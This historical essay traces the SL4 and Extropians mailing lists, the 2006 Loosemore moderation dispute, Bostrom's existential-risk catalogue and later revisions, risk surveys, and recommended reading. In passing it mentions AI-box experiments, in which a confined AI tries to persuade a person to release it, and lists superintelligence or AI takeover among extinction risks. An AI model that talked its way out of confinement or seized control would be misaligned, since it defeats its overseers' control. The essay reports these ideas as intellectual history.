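SL4's best-known moderation decision, in the summer of 2006, grew out of a dispute about a psychology experiment. Yudkowsky had sent the list an excerpt from his chapter on cognitive biases for Bostrom's book, including the "Linda problem". Subjects read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

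Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, objected on 3 May. In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) argued that people in ordinary conversation would quite likely take the second option to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement. On that reading the usual answer may be correct, because the first option is more probable if more than half of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are active feminists.

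Yudkowsky answered that psychologists had tested and rejected this explanation many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore replied that he had not made the argument Yudkowsky was attacking. He argued more broadly that the mental processes behind such answers might be parts of powerful, adaptive mechanisms that people could not think without. He named several researchers with whom he had discussed these questions, or who he believed would agree with him.

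On 25 August, Yudkowsky sent a long reply that dealt as much with Loosemore's competence as with his argument. The most damaging part was about a second experiment, in which subjects choose between strings of the letters G and R. Loosemore had tried it and picked the wrong string. He explained that he had noticed the proportions of the letters but overlooked that one string was shorter. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard explanation in the field, and that Loosemore could have found it in any introduction to the subject. Subjects judge a string's probability by how representative it looks. Yudkowsky also looked up two of the researchers Loosemore had named, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know which field they were arguing about.

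This was a fair criticism on the second experiment, but it did less to settle the first. A person who doesn't know the literature can still raise a sensible objection, and Yudkowsky's message referred Loosemore to two books without describing any of the experiments that had ruled out Loosemore's explanation. The message was also harsh, which Crocker's Rules would have permitted only if Loosemore had declared them.

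Yudkowsky did not yet accuse Loosemore of dishonesty, writing that he would not call his claims "bluffing", because Loosemore had no idea that the field existed. The next day, Loosemore was reposting his old messages to the list in numbered instalments. The ninth, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), repeated his criticism of the Linda problem under a new title. The reposts were bound to cause trouble because the list had a rule against covering the same ground twice.

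Yudkowsky banned Loosemore soon afterwards and told the other subscribers to stop discussing him. By then the charge had become more serious. Yudkowsky later justified the ban by saying that Loosemore had claimed to be an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy, and that this was obviously false. Loosemore denied any dishonesty. He wrote in 2012 that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context, and had banned him just after he offered to let an outside expert, whom anyone could propose, settle the question.

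People who had been on the list remembered the episode differently. One thought Loosemore had been undiplomatic but was clearly not a troll, and that Yudkowsky had called him one to avoid dealing with his arguments. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the psychology but that the ban was quite disproportionate, since a different member had spent years misunderstanding arguments about Gödel's theorem without being banned. A later reader criticised both men, saying that it was obnoxious to call for an adjudicator while losing an argument, but also that no party to a dispute should have the power to ban the other.

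That last criticism is the most persuasive, because the person who judged Loosemore's honesty was also his opponent, regardless of what Loosemore knew about psychology. The Extropians' 1996 rules had at least provided for someone else to hear an appeal.

### Whether the rules improved discussion

The first witness recalled that traffic on SL4 fell for months after the ban, probably because most participants were disgusted, and that many moved to a new list started by Goertzel. The decline may have had other causes. Another LessWrong member pointed out that people often withdraw from public quarrels no matter who is right.

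Former subscribers were divided about the quality of SL4's discussions in its better years. When LessWrong members discussed closing the list in 2011, one remembered "a bunch of nice things", including the first posting of Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring a hostile AI, several interesting exchanges between Wei Dai and Yudkowsky, and Justin Corwin's reports on his AI-box experiments, with part of a transcript. In these experiments, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Another former reader agreed that the list had a lot of good discussion, but complained of repetition, too little moderation and one member's persistent misunderstandings of basic computer science.

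One reader's complaint of repetition and weak moderation on SL4 is surprising, given the list's policy. The sniper method probably explains some of it. Removing one person can end a flame war, but it doesn't stop repetition, which builds up from acceptable messages by many people. Deering's sheepdog would have suited this problem better, as would a good set of links, which the reader also found lacking. A moderator can send people to the archive only if they can easily find things in it.

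LessWrong members also debated whether strict standards produce good discussion. One had argued that LessWrong's low tolerance for sloppy writing kept out trolls and pushed people to improve, and traced this attitude to SL4, next to which LessWrong seemed "a welcoming and friendly place". Another replied that discussion on SL4 had been significantly worse than on LessWrong, which suggested that strictness was not the cause of good discussion. Asked for details, the second member described a general impression of more poor messages and fewer good contributors on SL4, but had not allowed for differences in topic and acknowledged that SL4 was also smaller.

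This evidence is thin, and it comes from people who had already chosen LessWrong. A third member offered a different explanation, that LessWrong's voting system screened out poor comments and taught people what readers valued. If so, the two sites differed more in how often their standards were enforced than in how strict those standards were. On SL4 a writer might send fifty mediocre messages without hearing from a moderator, whereas on LessWrong readers could vote each one down within the hour.

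### Dissent and expertise

In 2012 Loosemore called the community around the Singularity Institute cult-like and said it ruthlessly suppressed dissent. He believed the real reason for his ban was his technical criticism of the institute's assumption that a superintelligent AI would be driven by a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes.

SL4's archive counts against the strong form of this charge. Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky's chapter on the list in June 2006, and Baum challenged his views on intelligence in July. Yudkowsky replied to both without banning them. Muehlhauser, replying to Loosemore, described his own long disagreements with Yudkowsky, who still supported him as the institute's director.

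There is also a good case for barring the basics. People who have spent years on a subject need somewhere to discuss its harder questions, and they cannot do so if each newcomer restarts the argument. Finney was right that some questions take a book to answer. The people these lists turned away had alternatives, since left-wing transhumanists could write to wta-talk and a beginner on SL4 could ask the same question on extropy-chat.

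But "the basics" covered different things on the two lists. On SL4 they were mostly matters of knowledge, such as evolution or a topic already in the archive, so a newcomer could catch up. On the Extropians' list they included the value of government and the desirability of death, on which well-informed people disagree. Someone who had read every book Finney recommended and still thought death acceptable was unwelcome. Judging by the written rules, the complaint about dissent applies better to the Extropians.

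SL4's rule was hard to apply because moderators had to decide what a poster should already know. An expert from a neighbouring field who rejects the standard account can look much like an amateur who has never heard of it. Yudkowsky took Loosemore for such an amateur. The messages give him some grounds for that, but it was risky for him to enforce a rule against ignorance while defending his own chapter.

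### The 2009 defence of moderation

Yudkowsky set out his general view in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), an essay for LessWrong, which he had recently helped to start. He argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and the discussion gets a little worse. The damage is greater if the fool is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to correct him, because he then dominates the conversation. A second fool joins, and the two talk to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave first, which makes the discussion worse still.

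He thought people from universities misjudged this danger because they had never needed to guard against it. A university can safely condemn censorship when its students pay thousands of dollars to enter and fear their professors' grades, but anyone can join an online community. He also suspected that an egalitarian instinct, useful in bands of hunter-gatherers, made people resist whoever held power over the group, including the moderator. He supported moderators even when they were his opponents in a community's internal politics, and found that they usually needed "urging on, not restraining".

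Yudkowsky answered the objection that moderators may abuse their power by saying that people alleged abuse more often than it happened. He wrote that a community with truly abusive moderators was "probably not worth saving" and that its members could leave, as he had once done. Leaving protects members if they have another forum to go to, but the community loses them. If the recollections of SL4 after August 2006 are accurate, some of its good members left because of what a moderator did, and the essay does not explain how a community might die that way.

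LessWrong's voting system gave readers part of the moderator's job. Yudkowsky urged them to use it. He bet that when readers hesitated to vote a comment down for fear of seeming to censor it, the comment was poor at least nine times out of ten, though he gave no evidence for the figure. Loosemore later commented on LessWrong, and readers voted some of his comments below minus three, the threshold for hiding them by default. He complained that all his contributions to one discussion had ended up in the trash within a day. Muehlhauser answered that nobody had deleted anything and that anyone could open the comments with a click. Loosemore afterwards compared the voting to a legislature shouting down one of its members, which he said many people would consider a sinister form of censorship.

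## How catalogues of catastrophic risks were made and passed on

Mailing list members who refused to go over the basics needed documents they could refer people to. The main one on human extinction was a paper by Bostrom, whose catalogue of risks had 23 entries in four classes. Over the next seven years, other writers shortened or reordered his catalogue or drew up their own, usually to reach different readers.

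### Two versions of an abstract

Bostrom (2001) announced the paper to the Extropians on 12 May 2001 in a message titled *Existential Risks*. He had presented it the month before at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The email included a "spoiler-warning" for anyone planning to hear it again at a conference in Berlin. It also contained the abstract and links to the full text as a web page and a Word file.

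Bostrom (2002) published the paper under the same title, but with a rewritten abstract, in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal. In the 2001 abstract, he described existential risks as threats that "endanger the survival of intelligent life" or could permanently ruin the potential of human civilisation. In the 2002 version, he referred to "our extinction" or the loss of everything that intelligent life from Earth might become. The formal definition in the published paper applies both outcomes to Earth-originating intelligent life, which an existential disaster would either annihilate or leave with its potential "permanently and drastically" curtailed.

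This wording suited transhumanists, many of whom hoped for successors who were not biologically human. If everybody moved into computers and the last human body died, the species would be gone, but under this definition that would not necessarily be a catastrophe. The 2001 phrase about human civilisation was less clear on this point.

The new abstract also gave nuclear holocaust as an example of a well-known threat, while the old one had named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Bostrom may have wanted to give readers outside transhumanism a familiar starting point. In a footnote he said that he had written a passage on defence spending before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he wanted.

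Bostrom thanked thirteen people by name for comments on the paper. They included people from the lists' circle, such as Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians list, and Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky. He also thanked the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 book *The End of the World* had covered some of the same ground. Bostrom also credited discussions with Bill Joy and the philosopher Peter Singer. He did not say how the comments had reached him, so the acknowledgements do not establish whether replies to the May 2001 message changed the paper.

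### The grid and the four classes

Bostrom measured a risk by its scope (the number of people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them), and its probability (the best current estimate of how likely it is). He drew scope and intensity as a grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
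| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence in prison or permanent brain damage would also be terminal for one person, because either would end their chance of the kind of life they wanted.

He then divided the bottom right-hand box into four classes, whose names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the definitions depend on "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives than people have now.

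| Class | Meaning | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear holocaust; shutdown of a simulation we live in; badly programmed superintelligence; genetically engineered organism; nanotechnology accident ("gray goo"); something unforeseen; physics disaster; natural disease; asteroid or comet; runaway global warming |
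| Crunches | Human life goes on but can never reach posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static society that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form | Takeover by an uploaded mind that enhances itself; flawed superintelligence; repressive world regime; something unforeseen |
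| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually loses almost everything of value | Erosion of potential or core values by evolution; destruction by aliens; something unforeseen |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. He put nanotechnology first because he expected a self-replicating weapon to be much easier to build than a defence against it. He also thought the weapon would be hard to regulate, since building it would take no rare isotopes or large factories. The simulation entry, ranked third, rests on his argument that future civilisations might run so many simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated. He thought it would be dishonest to omit the entry unless somebody refuted the argument. He ranked "something unforeseen" above natural disease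 and asteroids.

The order of the list mattered to Bostrom's advice, because most of the paper's case for pre-emptive force concerns the first entry, nanotechnology. If a country refused to join an international system for controlling dangerous nanotechnology, and persuasion failed, he thought other states should be ready to compel it, even if it had not attacked anyone. A reader who ranked nanotechnology sixth would have had much less reason to accept this.

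Superintelligence appears in two classes. Bostrom's example of a bang is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. This example fits its class awkwardly because the machine would itself be intelligent and would have come from Earth, so on a strict reading intelligent life would not have died out.

He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, gave shrieks a substantial probability, and thought hostile aliens could be left to future generations. He wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not give a date for this or a figure for any single entry. In principle, he explained, one could estimate the probability of each disaster, add up the results and subtract the total from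 one. His own figure also relied on indirect arguments, such as the possibility that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations because technologically advanced societies tend to destroy themselves.

### Sorting two scenarios

In Bostrom's classification, an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be global in scope, but its intensity would depend on what happened in the following centuries. If a nuclear winter killed everyone, the war would be a "bang". If a few people survived but their descendants never regained modern technology, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and ores, it would be a "crunch". If the survivors rebuilt, the war would fall in the same category as the thinning of the ozone layer, even with billions dead. Bostrom did not count a war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, though it might be terminal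 for the cities it destroyed.

A ban on further research by a world government that nobody can overthrow is a crunch if people are still much as they are today. It is a shriek if they have already enhanced themselves greatly and the government lets them realise only a small part of what they could achieve. If the government instead falls after ten years, the ban is a horrible but endurable event.

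The classes describe outcomes, but most of the entries are causes, so one cause can appear in several classes. Classifying a cause properly requires predicting its aftermath, which is usually the most uncertain part.

### Evolution and the loss of human values

Bostrom had described the first whimper to the Extropians before he wrote the paper. In November 1999, he sent them a letter he had submitted to the journal *Nature* about an article by the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. He thought Sterling's posthumans were too human. He argued that software can copy itself in a fraction of a second, so computing resources would soon be scarce, and evolution would favour beings that had "cast away all human rudiments" that did not help them reproduce. He presented this as a forecast and did not call it a disaster.

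By Bostrom's 2002 paper, evolution had become a listed risk, with an eleven-step argument in an appendix. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long, but uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost at once. Beings who spent some of their resources on unproductive pleasures, whom Bostrom called "hobbyists", could then lose to competitors who spent everything on growth.

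If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. If both groups started equal, and the hobbyists' resources grew by 9% a year and the others' by 10%, the hobbyists would hold about 29% of the total after a century and about 1% after five centuries, although they would be vastly richer than when they began. Without secure property rights, they might die out altogether. Bostrom suggested taxing the non-hobbyists, but a society that did this would fall behind any society that didn't, so the tax would work only under a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

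In autumn 2004 Bostrom told SL4 that he had finished "The Future of Human Evolution", an essay half-written since 2001. Michael Wilson, a subscriber with a strong interest in building AI, replied on 1 October in a long message that also answered several other people. Wilson called the essay insightful and said it covered much of what he had been trying to convey, in far more detail.

Another subscriber, Sebastian Hagen, was less convinced. The essay gave humour, love, art, sport and similar activities as examples of what makes human life worth living, but Hagen did not see their relevance. He wrote that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading, and admitted that this probably biased him. He worried that Bostrom's proposal would make minds much worse at solving problems. He also asked what right anyone had to call a future society morally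 insignificant if they could not understand it.

Wilson replied by asking what else human life consisted of. He wrote that if somebody had dealt with competition, being less efficient only meant that things took longer. He told Hagen that Hagen's cheerful willingness to transform himself was exactly what he had been worried about. Wilson thought it was a reason to want Bostrom's singleton, or at least to ensure that nobody could make such a change without the understanding and approval of everyone it might affect.

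Hagen had a better point about aliens. Two civilisations would be unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time, so the one with the long head start would probably win even if it had wasted some effort on art and friendship. Wilson accepted this but said the danger came from competition within one civilisation.

In a related discussion, Jeff Medina doubted that losing conscious experience would bring any evolutionary advantage, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Wilson answered that human subjectivity came from poor design and that a mind built without it would reason more efficiently. Neither had evidence about such minds. The question matters for the bleakest version of Bostrom's argument, because if consciousness is not a disadvantage, nobody has a competitive reason to give it up.

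Hagen's message also showed that someone might choose the change freely, before any competitor forced it on them. Bostrom later included this possibility in his account of the risk. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), a transcript of his speech at the 2006 Singularity Summit, covers "self-modification" as well as evolution in its entry on this risk. Bostrom said people might take a series of small steps that each seemed attractive and end up totally dehumanised. He did not mention SL4 in the talk, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

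### Bostrom's revision and Cascio's scale

Bostrom also updated the catalogue in his 2006 talk. He added a row to the grid for harms that last across generations and a column for harms that nobody would notice. He classed the loss of one beetle species as imperceptible but permanent, and ageing as global and terminal but not existential, because a later generation might still cure it.

He merged the two nanotechnology entries, moved superintelligence from fourth place to second, and added supervolcanoes and radiation from space. In 2002 he had left out supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts as too unlikely. He said the list was "to some extent arbitrary" and did not rank present dangers, since nobody yet had nanotechnological weapons. The transcript mistakenly has "non-anthropogenic" for "anthropogenic" in his comparison of natural and man-made risks, so one sentence wrongly presents natural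 risks as the greater threat.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist and co-founder of the environmental website Worldchanging, made a catalogue for a wider public. He was tired of hearing people talk about the end of the world without saying how bad it would be, and proposed "an Apocalypse Richter Scale of sorts", as he told Boing Boing (2007), a popular blog. Class 0 was a regional catastrophe and Class 1 a huge loss of human life. Class 2 was the end of civilisation, Class 3 of humanity, Class 4 of the biosphere and Class 5 of all life on the planet. In Class X, post-singularity beings took the Earth apart to make computronium, matter arranged for computing.

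Cascio put the same cause at several levels of his scale according to its strength, which avoided the difficulty of sorting causes by outcome. Moderate global warming was in Class 0, extreme warming in Class 1 and the worst case in Class 2. Asteroids appeared in most classes, from a minor impact up to a collision with a body the size of a dwarf planet. He also judged the natural world's prospects separately from humanity's. In Class 1, several billion people died and humanity's chance of recovery was moderate, but the ecosystem's was excellent.

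The scale circulated in excerpts. *eschatological taxonomy* (2007), a post on a personal blog, called it "too cool to miss" but copied out only Classes 0 and 1, which cover disasters that humanity survives, and linked to the rest.

### Choosing what to leave out

In *Classifying Extinction Risks*, Michael Anissimov compared how well the two schemes would appeal to the public. He thought Bostrom's was among the most complete and useful but also "the least marketable", because its references to posthumanity excluded everyone who was not a transhumanist. He predicted that it would never spread far beyond transhumanists. He was half right, since the idea of existential risk spread widely, but in 2013 Bostrom replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, names that do not mention posthumanity.

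Anissimov preferred Cascio's concrete examples but thought the list too long to pass around as a sound bite. He removed the natural risks as too improbable, nuclear war because he saw little evidence that it could kill everyone, and global warming partly because it already received so much money and attention. Of the eight risks left, the four he thought easier to explain were "neoviruses", "neobacteria", "cybernetic biota" (organisms with artificial parts or genetics) and "Drexlerian nanoweapons". The other four were runaway self-replicating machines and destructive "takeoffs" by an enhanced human, an uploaded mind or an AI. AI came last because it was hard to explain to a stranger, but someone who saw the list without the commentary could easily have thought AI was the least important risk.

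The catalogues also changed slightly as they were passed on. Anissimov told his readers that an existential risk could "set humanity way back", which drops Bostrom's requirement that the damage be permanent. One web copy of his essay lists Cascio's classes as 1 to 8, but the text below the list uses Cascio's own numbers, which start at 0, so "class 2" refers to two different disasters on the same page. The version on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog numbers the list correctly.

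Eric Klien, who had signed up for cryonics, incorporated the Lifeboat Foundation within months of the September 2001 attacks because he feared that ever smaller groups would be able to do ever more damage. Its programmes page aimed to be complete and, according to Anissimov, had an entry for almost every risk imaginable. A small charity could not work on all of them, so the foundation's August 2007 blog post, *Looking Human Extinction in the Face*, suggested which entries to ignore.

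The post dismissed the risk from particle accelerators because cosmic rays with far higher energies had struck the Earth for billions of years. It dismissed the risk of a simulation being shut down because nobody knew what would make a shutdown less likely. It gave lower priority to asteroids, climate change, nuclear war and terrorism. For natural risks, it recommended Laplace's law of succession. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have survived for roughly a thousand centuries, so their chance of dying out from natural causes in the next century would be about 1 in 1,002, or 0.1%.

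Bostrom had warned against relying too heavily on this kind of reasoning, but the Lifeboat post left his warning out. Even if natural disasters sterilised most planets like the Earth, anyone considering the risk would be living on one that had escaped. A record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Turchin and the 2008 volume

Alexei Turchin, a member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, took the same caution much further. His December 2008 post in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘existential risks’ category* argues that humanity may be near the end of a long, lucky period of stability, so that some natural disasters are overdue and even small human disturbances could set off a catastrophe.

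Turchin translated risk catalogues between English and Russian. He translated works by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Cirkovic and others into Russian, along with most of the Lifeboat website. His own book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, had a short preface by Bostrom and received money from the Russian movement. In September 2008 he was correcting a machine translation of it into English. He had reached page 27 of 390 and asked for help from a native speaker. A Russian publisher had already issued a shorter version under a title the publisher chose, *War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World*.

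In the book, Turchin set out to work out how disasters might interact over time, since all of them could occur in the same century. In an extract on bunkers, for example, he argued that a bunker large enough to keep developing technology would face the same dangers from terrorists, AI and nanorobots as the civilisation outside, while a smaller one would probably decline. If a first catastrophe left only a few bunkers in known places, a second nuclear war could finish off humanity with a limited number of strikes. He also pointed out that builders cannot foresee the next danger, citing the many gas shelters the Soviet Union built in the 1930s, which proved useless against heavy bombs.

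He was much less selective. In the same posts he passed on a Russian scientist's theory that Jupiter's moon Callisto might explode and bombard the Earth with comets, and described his own essay on whether somebody could ignite a giant planet. He acknowledged that he could not vouch for the Russian theories and that his essay was not a scientific article, but he wanted other people to check such ideas.

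Bostrom and Cirkovic solved part of this problem in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by assigning its subjects to different specialists. Oxford University Press published the book in July 2008, with contributions from 25 experts, including Yudkowsky, who wrote one chapter on cognitive biases and another on AI. The broader title allowed the book to cover terrorism and other disasters that humanity would very probably survive, and to discuss AI and nanotechnology alongside subjects that governments already took seriously.

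| Catalogue | Main contents | Left out or played down | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | 23 entries in four classes | Supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, loss of biodiversity | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| Bostrom's talk, 2006 | The same classes, with a larger grid | Nothing major; two nanotechnology entries merged | Nanotechnological weapons, then superintelligence |
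| Cascio, 2007 | Seven levels of severity | Probability | Regional catastrophe, as the mildest |
| Lifeboat post, 2007 | Rules for setting priorities | Accelerators, the simulation, most natural risks | No ranking |
| Anissimov | Eight man-made risks | Natural risks, nuclear war, climate, terrorism | Engineered viruses, as easy to explain |
| Turchin, 2008 | Many scenarios and how they interact | Very little | No single risk |
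| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Natural and man-made disasters, including social collapse | The requirement of permanent damage | Natural catastrophes, in the publisher's summary |

### The 2008 survey

The volume was launched on the first evening of a conference that Bostrom's institute held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, the organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a five-page report, summarised the answers. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%.

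The respondents were mainly academics with expertise in a particular global risk. Bostrom later warned that they might not represent experts in general. People who think extinction unlikely have less reason to spend four days at a conference about catastrophe, so the sample probably overrepresented people who were worried. Estimating the chance of extinction from all causes also requires a view on both pandemics and nanotechnology, and an expert on pandemics has no special knowledge of nanotechnology.

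People often set the 19% beside older estimates, but these measured different things.

| Source | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | 30% | Human extinction | 500 years |
| Bostrom, 2002 | 25% or more | Any existential disaster | Not stated |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | 50% | The end of present civilisation | This century |
| Stern Review, 2006 | 9.5% | Human extinction | 100 years |
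| Oxford survey, 2008 | 19% (median) | Human extinction | Before 2100 |

Rees is a British astronomer, and the Stern Review was a British government report on the economics of climate change. Its figure follows from an assumption of 0.1% a year, which the review used to decide how much weight to give future benefits. In the 2006 talk, Bostrom cited Leslie, Rees and himself as evidence that those who had studied the subject agreed the risk was alarmingly high. He also said that the numbers were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who believe in a large risk are more likely to write books about it. His audience could have missed a bigger problem, which is that Rees was not estimating the risk of extinction.

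### Separate entries, connected risks

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. A catalogue was a good remedy for this neglect because it listed unfamiliar dangers next to familiar ones and gave readers specific risks to investigate. Bostrom investigated physics disasters with the physicist Max Tegmark and published in *Nature* what he called a "very reassuring upper bound" on that risk.

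The entries rested on very different evidence. Astronomers could estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, but no comparable record exists for a simulation's shutdown or a nanotechnological arms race. Readers of a numbered list would miss this difference unless they read the text under each heading.

A list also separates dangers that affect one another, as Bostrom knew. He argued that superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The order in which the two arrived might therefore matter as much as the size of either risk. Resource depletion was most dangerous after some other disaster had destroyed modern technology. Bostrom explained these connections in the paper but could not show them in his ranking, and Anissimov's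 list of eight short titles left them out.

The lists also reflected what their compilers most wanted to protect. Bostrom counted technological arrest as an existential disaster because it would keep humanity from becoming posthuman. Someone content with a million peaceful years of ordinary human life would not call that a disaster. Cascio, who came from environmental writing, considered ecosystems' prospects of recovery separately, while Bostrom left loss of biodiversity out of his "bangs" category because he thought it unlikely to kill everyone.

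Later researchers tried to fix some of these weaknesses. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, classifies each scenario by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world and the failures that stop people from preventing or limiting it. An engineered virus and a volcanic eruption might then share an entry if both would cut off the food supply, and one precaution might help against both. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, which Turchin co-wrote, instead keeps the list of separate risks but colours each by how much preventive effort it calls for. AI is red, nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war are orange, and asteroids are green.

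Globaia's *Existential Risks*, a set of data visualisations updated in November 2026, differs most from the catalogues of the 2000s. It maps the connections between risks and the systems that amplify them, and describes itself as "not a comprehensive catalogue". Its definition is close to Bostrom's, but it describes the potential that humanity might lose as one for "flourishing" and doesn't mention posthumans. Globaia hopes the map will encourage people to see themselves as stewards of the planet. The map is also harder to pass on than Bostrom's four classes or Anissimov's eight titles, which a subscriber could paste into an email.

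## How reading lists selected and taught a common literature

List members could send a catalogue of risks in an email, but the arguments behind its entries often filled a book, so they also recommended reading. In 1996 the Extropians sent each new subscriber the titles of twelve books, on subjects from cryonics to private police forces. Ten years later, Yudkowsky was recommending two draft chapters of his own, one on errors of human judgment and one on AI.

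### The Extropians' twelve books

McFadzean listed the titles in his welcome message, just after encouraging newcomers to ask questions and telling them that a "handful of books" already held many of the answers. He did not explain each choice, but each book's purpose is fairly clear from its subject.

| Author | Books | What a newcomer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Churchland | *Matter and Consciousness* | How philosophers explain the mind, including as a physical process in the brain |
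| Roy Walford | *Maximum Life Span*; *The 120-Year Diet* | Why people might slow ageing, especially by eating less |
| Richard Dawkins | *The Selfish Gene*; *The Blind Watchmaker* | How natural selection produces complex design without a designer |
| Eric Drexler | *Engines of Creation*; *Unbounding the Future* | What machines could do if they built things atom by atom |
| David Friedman | *The Machinery of Freedom* | How private firms might supply even courts and police |
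| Alcor Life Extension Foundation | *Cryonics: Reaching for Tomorrow* | Why someone might have their body stored at low temperature after death |
| Hans Moravec | *Mind Children* | How robots might overtake people, and how people might move into machines |
| Julian Simon | *The Ultimate Resource* | Why human ingenuity might keep resources from running out |
| Ed Regis | *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* | Who was pursuing these ideas, in a humorous account by a science writer |

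The list was roughly alphabetical, so newcomers had no suggested starting point. The message also recommended two essays by More, "On Becoming Posthuman" and "The Extropian Principles", the latter then at version 2.5. Anyone without a web browser could ask for them by email.

In explaining the list, Finney connected the books with More's five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last of these means order that arises without central direction, as in a market, which is why the list included Friedman as well as Drexler. Finney wanted the books to give newcomers common ground for argument, which a short email could not do, and to show that Extropian hopes were "well-grounded expectations". He thought immortality or a world without governments might seem absurd to people who had not read them.

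That description suited some of the books better than others. Walford could point to experiments in which underfed animals lived longer, while Friedman was defending a political system that no modern country had tried. All twelve books also supported some part of the Extropian outlook. None was a full-length case by a biologist who doubted radical life extension or an ecologist who disputed Simon's optimism, so the "common ground" they gave newcomers was mostly knowledge of one side's arguments.

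The list also had no book that taught probability or the psychology of error, and none mainly about human extinction, although Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to the dangers of nanotechnology. Leslie's *The End of the World*, which is about extinction, came out only that year.

Yudkowsky has credited *Engines of Creation* and *Great Mambo Chicken* with making him a transhumanist. Both were well known among people with these interests, so he may not have found them through the welcome message.

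### What the Singularity Institute asked people to read

By 2004 the Singularity Institute had its own set of introductions. On 18 May Tyler Emerson, who had become the institute's executive director in March, sent SL4's subscribers a guide to them in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). The featured text, "What Is the Singularity?", named technologies that might produce greater-than-human intelligence, including AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and the computer emulation of a scanned brain.

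Readers of Moravec would have recognized some of these, but the institute was interested in them only as routes to greater intelligence, and life extension had become a by-product. The institute argued in the bulletin's closing statement that a large increase in intelligence would make diseases such as Alzheimer's and AIDS much easier to defeat, so a reader who accepted this had little reason to study Walford's diets.

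The institute concentrated on AI because it believed that a small organisation could do more for AI than for connecting brains to computers, and that AI would probably arrive first. It said it would also support other projects if it had the money.

Emerson was also planning an introduction for people who had never heard of SL4, whereas the Extropians' welcome message had reached only people who had already subscribed. The film *I, Robot* was due to open on 16 July 2004, and the institute wanted a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", to encourage critical thinking about whether Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics could make an AI moral. Emerson asked for writers, designers and promoters who could get the site ranked highly in searches related to the film.

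People who wanted to build the AI had to read more. The bulletin referred them to a page on SL4's wiki, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" (a seed AI is one designed to improve itself). The project had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for others with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. On the wiki page, Yudkowsky set apart the tasks a good programmer could do without dealing with "deep AI issues".

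By September 2005 some would-be AI programmers had their own mailing list, "seedaiwannabees". Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, moved one of its threads to SL4 so that more people could join. In that thread Michael Wilson, the subscriber who had praised Bostrom's essay on evolution the year before, was sceptical about the value of a large programming team. He wrote that he did not think anyone could solve the problem without building on earlier work, and he wanted programmers to study "the past failures of geniuses and fools alike".

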